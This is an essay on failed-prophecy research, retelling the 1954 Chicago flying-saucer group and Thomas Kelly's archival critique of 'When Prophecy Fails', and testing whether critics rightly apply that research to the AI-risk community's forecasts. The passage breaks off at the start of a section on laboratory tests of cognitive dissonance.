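# When predicted dates pass: failed prophecy research and the AI-risk community

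## What failed prophecy means and why critics apply it to AI risk

Psychologists and sociologists of religion speak of a failed prophecy when someone names a time for a world-changing event, other people rearrange their lives around it, and the event doesn't happen by then. In 1956 three American psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, published *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about a small flying-saucer group in Chicago whose predicted flood never came. They argued that committed believers can become more fervent after such a failure and then start recruiting. Later researchers have criticized both the book's account of the group and its general claim, but people still cite the book when a movement's forecast fails.

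Critics have recently compared the AI-risk community to a doomsday sect. The community is a loose network of researchers, forecasters, writers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some of them publish predicted dates. Critics say members will hold their beliefs more strongly when the dates pass, as sects supposedly do.

### The accusation

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the AI-risk movement has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Millenarianism is the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, usually through catastrophe. Andreessen quoted Wikipedia's definition and inserted AI equivalents in square brackets, so that the believers became "AI risk doomers" and the dramatic events became AI bans and airstrikes on data centres. He complained that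 the movement's predictions could never be proved wrong, asking "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and reporting that the question mostly goes unanswered. He did not mention predicted dates that had passed.

The prediction about behaviour comes from Pessimists Archive (2023), a project that collects old scares about new technology. Its essay compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and one of the most pessimistic voices on AI, with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who forecast mass famine in *The Population Bomb* in 1968. The famines did not come, but at 90 Ehrlich still maintained that he had only got the dates wrong. The essay calls Yudkowsky a "doomsday cultist" and predicts that he will do the same. Pessimists Archive asks him for the latest date at which he would admit error if everyone were still alive, and answers for him that there is none.

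Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had drawn a more careful parallel years before. In his article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, and developed the argument in a 2010 book with the same main title. But he was writing chiefly about the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected to upload their minds into machines and live forever, and looked forward to it. His work therefore supports the claim that apocalyptic religion shaped some hopes for AI, but citing it against people who fear human extinction stretches it.

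Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) does the stretching explicitly by fitting the fearful version to a six-stage template: a corrupted world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. This doesn't follow, because a real danger can also fit the template. One of Thelot's own examples of the rescue stage is an asteroid that scientists deflect at the last second, and asteroids do hit planets.

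Critics were still making the accusation in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic that September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, quoted his words alongside Ehrlich's.

### What the 1956 hypothesis requires

Festinger and his colleagues explained the fervour through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions, which people are said to be driven to reduce. Someone who has left a job to await a flood feels this discomfort strongly when the morning arrives dry. Dropping the belief would remove the conflict, but it would mean admitting that the sacrifice was for nothing. The believer can instead explain the failure away. Such explanations are uncomfortable to hold alone,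 and each new convert makes the belief look a little more reasonable, so believers try to win other people over.

The psychologists did not expect this of every disappointed believer. They set five conditions:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it bears on what he or she does.
2. The believer has committed to it through some important action that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it unequivocally.
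4. The refuting events happen, and the believer recognizes them.
5. The believer has social support from fellow believers.

Conviction and commitment make the belief hard to give up, even under pressure from a specific prediction that the believer recognizes has failed. Whether the believer can withstand that pressure depends on the company of others, since a person alone with a failed prophecy would probably let the belief go.

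This list raises a problem for the critics' case. Andreessen says that the AI-risk position cannot be falsified. If he is right, the third condition is not met, no disconfirmation can occur, and the 1956 hypothesis does not apply to these people. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, makes both charges, saying that none of the doomers' arguments is falsifiable and that when they miss "they just move the timeline". But people can only move a timeline if they had one that events could contradict. Both complaints can still be fair if they are about different claims.

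Critics also usually predict less than the hypothesis does. Pessimists Archive expects Yudkowsky to carry on as before, whereas Festinger and his colleagues expected believers to become more convinced and recruit more. Many people in economics and football keep their views after a bad forecast, so persistence alone would be weak evidence that a group resembles a sect.

### Who the AI-risk community are

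The AI-risk community has no membership list and no agreed date for the catastrophe it fears. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. It describes a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts, many of whom dislike the word "doomer". The interviewees include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The community also includes protest groups such as Stop AI, whose posters say that AI will kill us all. Some members work at the companies that build the systems they fear.

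People concerned about AI risk agree on fairly little. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). A signatory could think the risk was one percent or ninety, and could expect the dangerous systems in three years or in fifty. The Chicago group expected one flood on one morning, whereas a single failed date for AI would embarrass some of the signatories, vindicate others and leave many unmoved.

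### Three kinds of claim

People in the community make claims of at least three kinds, and the sect comparison runs them together.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive. People most often forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and the differences affect whether a forecast counts as correct. Lovely defines AGI as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better, which is a higher bar. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was using a different milestone in November 2026. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the group expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to match the employees of an AI laboratory, sometime in 2027. That system could exist by the end of 2027 even if AGI by Lovely's definition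 did not.

Careful forecasters state a timeline as probabilities spread over years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50 percent by 2035 and 80 percent by 2050. Their median forecast is 2035, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If 2028 ends without AGI, the forecast is only slightly weakened, because it gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. Even a missed median is ordinary, since forecasters whose probabilities are sound should expect half of their medians to pass before the predicted event happens. A passing date can count against a timeline, but how much depends on the probability the forecaster had placed before that date.

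A conditional risk claim is about what will happen if a certain kind of AI is built, and gives no date for building it. Yudkowsky made such a claim in his best-known sentence, which Pessimists Archive quotes from *Time* magazine. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that his argument did not require us to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, quoted that statement after a critic attacked him over survey results about arrival dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the reply, told Lovely years later that the case "isn't about imminence".

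The passing of a date cannot refute a claim like that, but other evidence can. If people built superhumanly smart systems and lived alongside them for decades, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Evidence about how present systems behave as they grow more capable might count for or against it sooner. This only partly answers Andreessen's question about a testable hypothesis, because the clearest test would be to build such systems, which the community wants nobody to do.

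Politicians and their advisers often don't make this distinction. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, declared the "notion of imminent AGI" effectively proven wrong, and his colleague David Sacks said the same of the doomers' narratives in general. Krishnan's remark is about a timeline and can be disputed on the evidence. Sacks's remark also covers the conditional claim, and a slow year for AI has no bearing on that. Gary Marcus keeps the two claims apart in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He attacks the forecasts of imminent AGI as overselling but shares some of the doomers' aims, and he worries that their false alarms will leave nobody listening when real AGI comes.

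This defence has a weakness, however, because a claim without a date cannot justify urgency. Campaigners who ask for emergency laws this year rely on the dangerous systems being reasonably near. If their timeline fails, part of their argument for haste fails too, even though the conditional claim stands. How near the systems must be is debatable. Helen Toner, a former board member of the AI company OpenAI, told Lovely that AGI at any point in the next 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem.

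The remaining kind of claim is a warning of a specific near-term harm, such as AI destroying a certain share of jobs within five years or a model already on sale helping an amateur make a pathogen. Passing dates are most useful for testing this kind of claim, because the harm is familiar and people will be around to measure it. Andreessen runs such a test in the same essay. He writes that pundits spent the 2000s and 2010s predicting mass unemployment from outsourcing and automation, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. This is a proper use of a passing date, whether or not he is right to infer that AI will be no different, but it has no bearing on whether a superhuman system would be safe.

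Many of the statements that reach newspapers are mixtures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (that is, work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent within the next decade. If the catastrophe needs a certain kind of AI to exist first, a figure like his is a product:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(that AI exists by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given that AI)

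The left-hand factor is a timeline, and the right-hand factor is a conditional risk claim. One forecaster can reach 10 percent by giving such AI a 50 percent chance of being built this decade and a 20 percent chance of causing disaster if it is. Another can reach the same figure with the two numbers swapped. If the decade ends and nobody has built the AI, both forecasters expected it too soon, the first more so, and neither has learned anything about the danger. If the AI arrives early and the rest of the decade is peaceful, the outcome counts more against the second forecaster, who rated the danger higher. Judging either forecast therefore requires knowing whether the AI was built, as well as that the world didn't end.

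The strength of the wording also matters. In the 1970 sentence that the Issues & Insights editors quote, Ehrlich said that 100 to 200 million people a year *will* starve during the next ten years, and he was wrong. Coxon wrote "could", which no passing date can refute. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, was more exact. In November 2026 he gave a chance of "maybe 20%" that problems with misaligned AI would end normal life for his readers within a year, by death, enslavement or collateral damage. If his readers are still living normally in November 2027, the outcome he considered about 80% likely will have happened. That would be some evidence against him, but far weaker than the evidence against the Chicago group when its predicted flood did not come.

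### Why extinction forecasts are awkward to score

Any list of extinction forecasts compiled by living people will contain no successes, whether the danger is large or small, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Past failures therefore can't show that the danger is small, though a popular argument relies on them. Geraci (2018), in *Engineering Prophecies*, asks why anyone should believe the latest promises when "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true", and Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 announcements that the end was near. Such a list does show that people readily predict the end of the world on poor grounds, which is a reason to ask for good ones. Geraci grants that Moravec and Kurzweil have a better basis for their forecasts than a prophetic vision, since they argue from measurable trends in technology.

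The excuse doesn't apply to every failed alarm. Famines leave survivors, and so would most nuclear wars, so the record of failed predictions about them is informative. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews a series of failed predictions, from overpopulation to resource depletion, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. It also acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which has to be judged separately from the trend.

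A second difficulty is that a warning may prevent the disaster it predicts. If governments ban a type of system and developers obey, the claim that building it would cause disaster goes untested. Critics suspect that this gives forecasters an excuse. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains that if AI layoffs come, the alarmists will call that proof, and if they don't, the alarmists will say "we caught it just in time" or that the harm is merely late. The suspicion is reasonable, given that the Chicago group credited its own all-night vigil with saving the world. A real case of prevention requires an act that other people can inspect and a plausible account of how it averted the disaster. The community's own complaints about policy also make the excuse harder to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be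 getting worse, and someone who thinks so can hardly credit policy with averting the harm.

Because the final event is so hard to score, the more useful tests are earlier forecasts of AI capabilities and survivable incidents. Members of the community can also say in advance what would change their minds, as Pessimists Archive demanded. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the community argues, partly meets that demand. It proposes that if 2028 arrives with more signs of mounting danger but no doom, readers should treat their own sense of dread as the more urgent problem, though it does not propose that they conclude AI is safe.

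## The Chicago flying-saucer group of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages. She took them down by automatic writing, in which a spirit or other force supposedly moves the writer's hand. During 1954 the messages grew more specific. One of the senders claimed to be Jesus, and Martin came to think that she was the Virgin Mary reborn. According to the messages, a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would collect her and her followers before it began.

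Her most important followers were Charles and Lillian Laughead, who had been medical missionaries in Egypt before they turned to the occult. Charles was a physician at Michigan State University's student health centre. The couple passed Martin's teachings on to a flying-saucer discussion group they ran at their home in East Lansing, Michigan, so the believers met in two places about 200 miles apart.

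### The story as the psychologists told it

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter had their hypothesis before they heard of Martin. In the foreword to *When Prophecy Fails*, they explained that they had been relying on historical records of failed prophecies until they happened to find a movement whose predicted date had not yet passed. A Chicago newspaper had run a story about the flood after Charles Laughead wrote to the press. Festinger then gathered a few psychologists and students who, according to Chicago magazine, posed as converts. They could now watch the same believers before and after the failure, which historians cannot do. The book calls Martin "Marian Keech" and Laughead "Dr. Armstrong".

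According to *When Prophecy Fails*, the group made one short bid for publicity in August and September 1954, with two press announcements and a few talks, and then became secretive. Its members turned most reporters away and did little to attract newcomers. The book's argument depends on this quiet period, because if the believers had been recruiting hard all along, their recruiting after the prophecy failed would show nothing about the effect of the failure.

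The argument also depended on believers having suffered for their belief, as Charles Laughead had. Michigan State dismissed him in December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively, and newspapers across the country mocked him.

The group then waited for pickups that never came. On 17 December a man calling himself Captain Video phoned to say that a saucer would land in Martin's back yard at four that afternoon. He was almost certainly a prankster, but the believers took every call seriously in case a spaceman was speaking in code, according to bheater's *The People of Outer Space Could Communicate With the Group by Phone*. They removed all the metal from their bodies, which they thought essential for boarding a saucer, and went out to scan the sky. Martin abruptly went back indoors after ten minutes, and the last of the others gave up at half past five, according to WWRN's *The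 Christmas the Aliens Didn't Come*, which follows the book's account.

They tried again on the night of 20 December. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and prepared stamped envelopes as passports. Martin sent them outside more than once, and some left for good as successive deadlines passed. The psychologists concluded from these hours that the believers had met a disconfirmation they could not overlook.

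At 4:45 in the morning Martin wrote what became known as the Christmas message. According to the message, the little group had spread so much light by sitting up all night that God had called off the flood. The psychologists read this as the rationalization they had expected, since it let the believers keep the prophecy and take credit for the outcome. That afternoon, according to the timeline in The Beachwood Reporter, the group telephoned newspapers and asked for interviews. The psychologists used this reversal as their main evidence that the prophecy's failure had led the group to proselytize.

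On Christmas Eve the believers sang carols and hoped that the spacemen would turn up late. About 200 unruly spectators gathered, and somebody called the police. Two days later the authorities issued a warrant for Martin and Laughead. Martin was threatened with committal to a mental hospital and fled the Chicago area, while the Laugheads fought accusations of insanity to keep their children. The followers scattered, but the psychologists maintained that Martin and the Laugheads' faith remained "firm, unshaken and lasting", and that the movement might have grown if its members had been better at spreading their beliefs.

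Thomas Kelly (2025) disputes almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Kelly, an independent scholar with a doctorate in political science, read the book out of personal interest. He told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that its anecdotes often seemed to undermine its thesis. He went through flying-saucer magazines of the 1950s and a box of Festinger's papers that the University of Michigan library had recently unsealed. The box holds transcripts, telephone logs and the observers' notes.

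### Recruiting before the flood date

In April 1954, eight months before the predicted date, Martin wrote down a message from an alien called Elder Brother, who told her to search for followers, or "little fishes". She received other messages that spring telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead told one of the observers that the aliens had also assigned jobs. Lillian was to send copies of the messages to every flying-saucer club she could reach in the country, and Charles was to organize the publicity.

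Charles placed one of the messages in the magazine *Roundhouse* in May. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients of his August letter had published it or asked for more. But Kelly found the letter in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, with an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and a sequel in the October issue. That autumn, Martin published a short piece in *Mystic Magazine* about a flying saucer she said she had seen in 1918. A clipping of it survives among Festinger's papers, but he and his colleagues left it out of the book.

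The observers' notes also describe Martin recruiting locally. She told the observers that her job until the cataclysm was to gather new followers. She thought the local police were persecuting her over her work with high-school students, and parent-teacher groups objected to her talking to children. Evidence from outside the research team partly supports the notes. The police charged Martin with contributing to the delinquency of minors, and Chicago magazine quotes their explanation that neighbourhood children had talked with her about space travel and some had trouble sleeping afterwards.

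Festinger and Schachter also wrote up a long session with five teenagers who came to the house before the flood date. A follower whom the book calls Bertha, who spoke as "the creator" in trances, told the visitors that they would be saved. Laughead looked them in the eye and said that only 144,000 people would be, adding, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?" The two psychologists called this "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids." Their description is hard to reconcile with the book's account, in which the believers barely recruit until the prophecy has failed.

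Some of Kelly's evidence is weakened by its date. On 18 December Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and on the 19th the observers noted that Martin was handing callers over to lieutenants. Both entries were written before the flood date but after Captain Video's saucer had failed to land, so the psychologists could count them as responses to a first failure. Riecken also wrote that nobody had sought converts and that the members were welcoming people who came to them. The instructions, letters and magazine pieces from the spring and autumn predate the failed landing, so the objection about timing does not apply to them.

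They can be set aside only by applying the theory very broadly. Among the messages Laughead published in May was a promise of a mass landing of aliens that summer. But if every predicted landing that doesn't happen counts as a disconfirmation, a group that keeps predicting landings will always have a recent disconfirmation, and any recruiting it does will appear to follow from failure.

Two of Martin's visitors show how this affected the book. Early in December a stranger selling cemetery lots came to her door. Martin told him that burial was the least of her worries, invited him in, and spent over an hour with another follower explaining the prediction to him. He promised to come back to hear more but never did. On 18 December an Air Force sergeant telephoned for an appointment and came that afternoon. Martin took him up to the attic, lectured him for more than an hour and a half on her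 messages and the coming cataclysm, and sent him home to meditate and pray. The two visits were nearly the same. Yet the psychologists put the salesman's visit in their account of a group that hardly recruited, and cited the sergeant's as an example of "the time and energy being devoted to such activity at this time." The only difference that could justify this is that an expected saucer had failed to arrive the day before the sergeant came. But the psychologists were supposed to be finding out whether a missed saucer changes how believers treat visitors, and here they used it to decide how to describe the visits.

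Kelly does not try to measure how much the group recruited in any given week. His examples prove that recruiting went on for most of 1954, which refutes the claim that the group was quiet, but they don't prove that it was as intense in October as on 21 December. Both accounts do show a change in how the believers treated reporters, refusing most of them before the predicted date and telephoning them after it.

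Kelly thinks this has an ordinary explanation. People who expected to leave the planet that night had little reason to talk to a newspaper that had been mocking them, and once they found they were staying, they wanted to give their own side. This is plausible, but giving reporters their own side of a failed prophecy is close to what the psychologists said the group was doing, so Kelly disputes the group's motive more than its behaviour. It seems more damaging to the psychologists' account that the behaviour was so brief. As far as anyone recorded, the burst of publicity lasted from the afternoon of 21 December to the carols on the 24th. Marsh Ray, a paid observer who first met the group on Christmas Day, reported that nobody was leading it and that he could see no recruitment process.

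### Brother Henry

The psychologists wrote that they had influenced the group as little as circumstances allowed. Many years later, in a memorial essay for Schachter, Festinger said that Riecken had come to be seen "almost as a minor leader". The 1954 notes describe much more influence than that.

At a November meeting in Martin's house, the observer Doris Bosted sat meditating to recorded music with the others while they waited for "the man from Minneapolis". When Riecken arrived, Martin introduced him as Brother Henry, a title she had given to nobody else, and asked whether he had a message for them. Later that evening Bertha panicked during a trance and begged him to pray for her. In early December Martin told Riecken that no one was to contradict him. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought "any kind of message at all". He also encouraged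 this view of him by telling Bertha that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods. Two days before the flood date, Martin wrote out a message naming him the favourite son of God.

Kelly reconstructs the night itself from Riecken's and Festinger's notes, and in this account Riecken took an active part. When no saucer came, Martin produced a first message to rescue the prediction. Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense", pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead went after him. Indoors, Martin wept and said that black beasts were breathing germs into people to break up the group.

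Outside, Riecken told Laughead that his faith was faltering and asked for help. In a long speech, Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and cut every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe," he said. He would not doubt even if they had to tell the press the next day that they had been wrong. Riecken thanked him for giving him "just what I was looking for", went back in looking ecstatic, and announced that his doubts were gone and that he must confer with his brothers Stanley and Leon. Martin "brightened up fantastically", Festinger recorded, and started writing the Christmas message.

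Laughead's speech could be a textbook illustration of the hypothesis, since he lists what he has sacrificed and concludes that he has to believe. But he was also comforting a frightened friend who ranked above him in the group, and people in that position often sound surer than they are. We can't know what Laughead would have said if Riecken had left him alone. His list of sacrifices is better evidence than his certainty, because he really had lost his job and his reputation.

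Kelly goes further and writes that Riecken drove Martin's despair, Laughead's affirmation and the Christmas message. The claim about the message is only partly convincing. Riecken had sneered at one explanation and Martin gave a better one when he returned, so he very likely affected the message's timing and perhaps its content. However, Martin had begun explaining the failure away before Riecken walked out, and she might well have continued without him. Kelly also says in his summary that Riecken later admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. But the passage Kelly quotes is from notes written at the time, dated 20–21 December, and in it Riecken says only that he precipitated "what seems to have been quite a scene inside of the house".

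Even on the narrower reading, the night did not test what believers do when left to themselves. It is also unclear whether the interference pushed the group toward keeping its belief or giving it up. Kelly argues that the group fell apart despite its observers' encouragement, which makes the failure of the hypothesis look worse. But Riecken spent part of that night attacking the belief before he began supporting it. The only safe inference is that the interference made the case poor evidence for both Festinger's account and the opposite one.

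### Invented messages, a sealed box and the Laughead children

Elizabeth "Liz" Williams, a paid observer, approached the Laugheads in November with a story that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood. She saw that it impressed them and emphasized the flood when she retold it. By mid-December she was constantly at their home. She also held automatic-writing sessions for a woman in the East Lansing group whom she privately admitted hating, and pretended to pass on messages from extraterrestrials. When the woman doubted her powers, Williams regretted not having collected more inside information from Chicago to make the act convincing.

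In the weeks before the flood date, Martin told the Chicago observers that people were strangely coming into the movement, citing Williams and Frank Nall, the other observer in East Lansing, as her two examples. The observers noted that she took the pair as "independent confirmation of the whole business". By The Debrief's count, the authors and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. Support from fellow believers is one of the hypothesis's five conditions, but much of the support in this group came from observers who were only pretending to believe.

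Riecken made more use of his rank after the date had passed. He announced that he was the "earthly verifier", who would compare the members' accounts with what the Space Brothers already knew, and used this pretext to interview them one by one. He also gained access to a box of Martin's private papers and sealed prophecies. According to notes from January 1955, he examined the box, bound it with a magical "Seal of Protection" and gave it to Don Salzman, a paid observer. In the book, however, the psychologists wrote that the box was kept by a sincere follower, "Mark", who wanted some of his own documents from it but did not dare to break the seal. They used his reluctance as an example of belief outlasting disconfirmation. Kelly thinks they made the incident up, and it is hard to see another explanation unless the box later changed hands.

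The episode with the Laughead children mainly raises ethical questions, though it also bears on the argument. Charles Laughead's sister feared that he and Lillian were neglecting their children and asked for somebody to check on them. A clinical psychologist from the university, "Miss Baldwin" in Kelly's account, went to the house. Williams met her, revealed that she herself was a covert researcher who was also looking after the children, and told her to stop and verify the story with her superior. Baldwin took offence but dropped the inquiry when ordered to. After the flood date, the eldest daughter wanted to fetch her parents from Chicago. Williams and Nall feared legal trouble for themselves and invoked the authority of Sananda, one of Martin's spirit contacts, to keep her in Michigan. By then a probate court had taken custody of the youngest child. Nall took the Laugheads' son for a drive,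 partly to give a court officer time to reach the house before the boy could leave with his sister.

In the book, the psychologists blamed outside pressure for the end of the movement, and much of that pressure came from the legal trouble over the Laugheads' sanity and children. They did not disclose that their own observers had been involved in that trouble since before the flood date, first holding off an investigator and then helping a court officer.

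### What became of the belief

The Saucerian, a flying-saucer magazine edited by Gray Barker, ran a feature on the group in 1955. Martin told Barker that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically" by the spacemen. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper, citing the New Testament, that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Kelly calls this recanting, and points out that the 1956 book still presented her as fully committed.

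Calling Martin's later statements "recanting" overstates how far they support Kelly's case. The Debrief describes her position as more nuanced than an admission of error, and that seems right. She had her followers strip the metal from their clothes and stand in the yard, so she was expecting a vehicle. When she said afterwards that she had never expected to be physically collected, she was changing what the prediction meant rather than admitting it was wrong. This is a rationalization in the ordinary sense, and a different one from the Christmas message. Her later statement that no one can know the hour comes closer to a revision, because she gave up the power to name dates.

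Martin later moved west, took the name Sister Thedra and taught for decades. Her followers compiled her messages into twenty-four volumes. Kelly reports that none of these volumes defends the flood prediction or promotes the Christmas message. In one, the followers write that they have very little understanding of what happened in 1954, which suggests that nobody from the original circle had stayed with her. The Laugheads also went quiet about those events. In February 1955 Lillian published an article in *Mystic Magazine*, whose readers would have been receptive, but she wrote about the symbols in alleged alien footprints. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted.

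This silence is indirect evidence about what these three people believed. If Martin had gone on believing that her group saved the world, it would be odd for her never to mention it to pupils who would have been delighted to hear it. But embarrassment or the memory of a warrant could also have kept her quiet, and the Christmas message left little to preach about because the flood had been called off. Lillian's article, in an issue dated February, may have gone to the printer only weeks after the flood date or even before it. The silence is much more direct evidence against the other half of the hypothesis. Festinger and his colleagues predicted that believers would try to win people over to the failed prophecy, but Martin had an audience for nearly forty years and apparently didn't try.

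Belief seems to have lasted for a while, and Kelly accepts that the members kept their beliefs for some days after the 21st. After Christmas Martin was hiding from the police at a house in Winnetka, another suburb, where she insisted that aliens had hidden among the crowd at the carols. A young follower there told Ray that the younger people felt let down, saying "we wanted action and nothing happened." A follower called Edna was still writing to Martin for messages in January, which shows continuing interest but not necessarily continuing faith. Some members gave Martin money for her journey, but Ray noted that it was not for the sect's cause. In May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer, which the psychologists used as evidence of persistence. But the prediction came from Neva Dell Hunter, a Detroit medium who had been a friendly rival of Martin's and had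 at times cast doubt on the December date.

The group did not last the winter. Flying-saucer clubs of the period often folded within months because of quarrels and boredom, so the failed date alone cannot explain the break-up. The psychologists argued that legal trouble ended the movement while its members still believed. That might explain Martin's flight, but it explains less well why some people left before the last deadline had passed, when the warrant was still days away. One of them, a new follower called "Manya", went for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back.

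Festinger and his co-authors described such people. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), which set out the general theory, he gave a different picture of the same group.

| | *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) | *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction before the date | Of 33 people at the East Lansing meetings, 8 were heavily committed, 7 somewhat doubtful, and 18 could "hardly be called members" | A group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages |
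| Sceptics | Some close to "almost complete skepticism" | "Quite rare", and found only among people who had not joined by choice |
| After the failed pickups | Several followers drift away or leave | Conviction "did not seem to waver at all, at least on the surface" |

The two counts may not cover the same people, since the earlier one includes only East Lansing. But the group had eight committed members at one of its two centres and an unspecified number of regulars at the other. However one defines the group, its faith looks nearly unanimous, as in the 1957 version, only if one leaves out the doubters whom Festinger had already described in print. Anyone with both books could have noticed this in 1957, so this part of Kelly's case didn't depend on archival research.

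### The replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of flying-saucer and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on proselytizing was too narrow. He would have liked more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to flying saucers deepened after the prophecy failed. All three travelled to Latin America to study alien messages with another occult writer, and Martin made the messages her life's work. Gulyas shares Kelly's worries about the infiltration, but doesn't think flaws in one study damage the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think.

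Kelly had anticipated the point about deepening belief. Festinger and his colleagues cited the Millerites, an American Christian movement that expected Christ's return in 1844, as believers whom events had proved wrong, but they did not claim that events had refuted Christianity. Kelly argues that faith in aliens is likewise the background religion here, so only continued faith in Martin's flood or in the Christmas message would count as surviving disconfirmation. This is a fair test of the 1956 hypothesis, because the Laugheads believed in saucers before they met Martin and could consistently go on doing so. But it leaves out Gulyas's observation that a person can drop a failed date and become more attached to the worldview that produced it. Anyone studying how a movement responds to a failed prediction therefore has to examine the date and the worldview separately. The Chicago leaders gave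 up the date but kept the worldview.

In a review of research on failed prophecy, Dawson (1999) had already recommended studying all the ways groups manage dissonance, not only the response Festinger's team predicted. On this approach, Martin's talk of a spiritual pickup is an ordinary way of limiting the damage from a failed prediction and need not be a sign of either fervour or surrender.

*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a QOSHE column by the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends the theory in response to a New Yorker article that asked whether cognitive dissonance is real. They write that the original theory does not predict that people always intensify a belief after disconfirmation or that the intensification lasts forever; the psychologists of 1956 had tied it to five precise conditions. They also call the Chicago study old and based on highly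 subjective methods that psychologists now rarely use, and say that the theory's support comes from later experiments.

They are right about the theory. If the hypothesis allows for a short burst of fervour, then a group that telephones the newspapers on Tuesday and has dissolved by February doesn't contradict it. But this reply can't defend the book, in which Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the leaders' faith was lasting. It also makes the hypothesis less useful for predicting how people will behave. A few days of talking to reporters is much less than the enduring zeal that Festinger and his colleagues invoked to explain the spread of early Christianity, and less than what critics of AI-risk groups mean when they say that believers double down.

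People in the AI-risk community had used the book too. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, opens by noting that Kelly's findings should affect Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", which relied on the Chicago study as a source. One commenter pointed out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team are a better example of their own theory than Martin was, because they made a bold prediction, watched it fail, bent the evidence, and campaigned successfully to make the world believe the prediction.

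Somebody replied that the two cases differ, because a few psychologists protecting their careers are not a congregation, and a claim about how a group behaved is much harder to check than whether a flood came. They also argued that if the psychologists privately saw that they had been wrong and published anyway, they had changed their minds, which is the opposite of what the theory says. The commenter accepted these objections. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what the psychologists actually thought, because the theory applies to people who deceive themselves but not to those who merely lie.

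The same commenter, who had read neither the 1956 book nor the archive, doubted that Kelly had shown that the three researchers knew their central claims were false. Kelly does show that they interfered more than they admitted, but that is a separate charge. He also shows that they wrote down a great deal of evidence against the quiet period and left it out. This could be fraud, or the three men could have been unable to see the salesman and the sergeant as the same kind of visitor because they had staked a theory on one group. The sealed box is the hardest item to explain innocently, since Riecken had sealed it himself. Kelly ends by saying that the notes force the conclusion that the misrepresentations were intentional, though a few paragraphs earlier he says there is no record of whether any of the three still believed in their theory by then.

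## Laboratory tests of cognitive dissonance

The archival evidence against the Chicago study removes the best-known illustration of cognitive dissonance, but psychologists don't base the theory on that study. In their QOSHE column, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point to thousands of later experiments on people who make hard decisions, put in effort or act against their values. If those experiments are sound, the theory doesn't need the Chicago study. Since 2024, however, psychologists have been arguing about whether the most popular kind of experiment is sound.

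### One dollar or twenty

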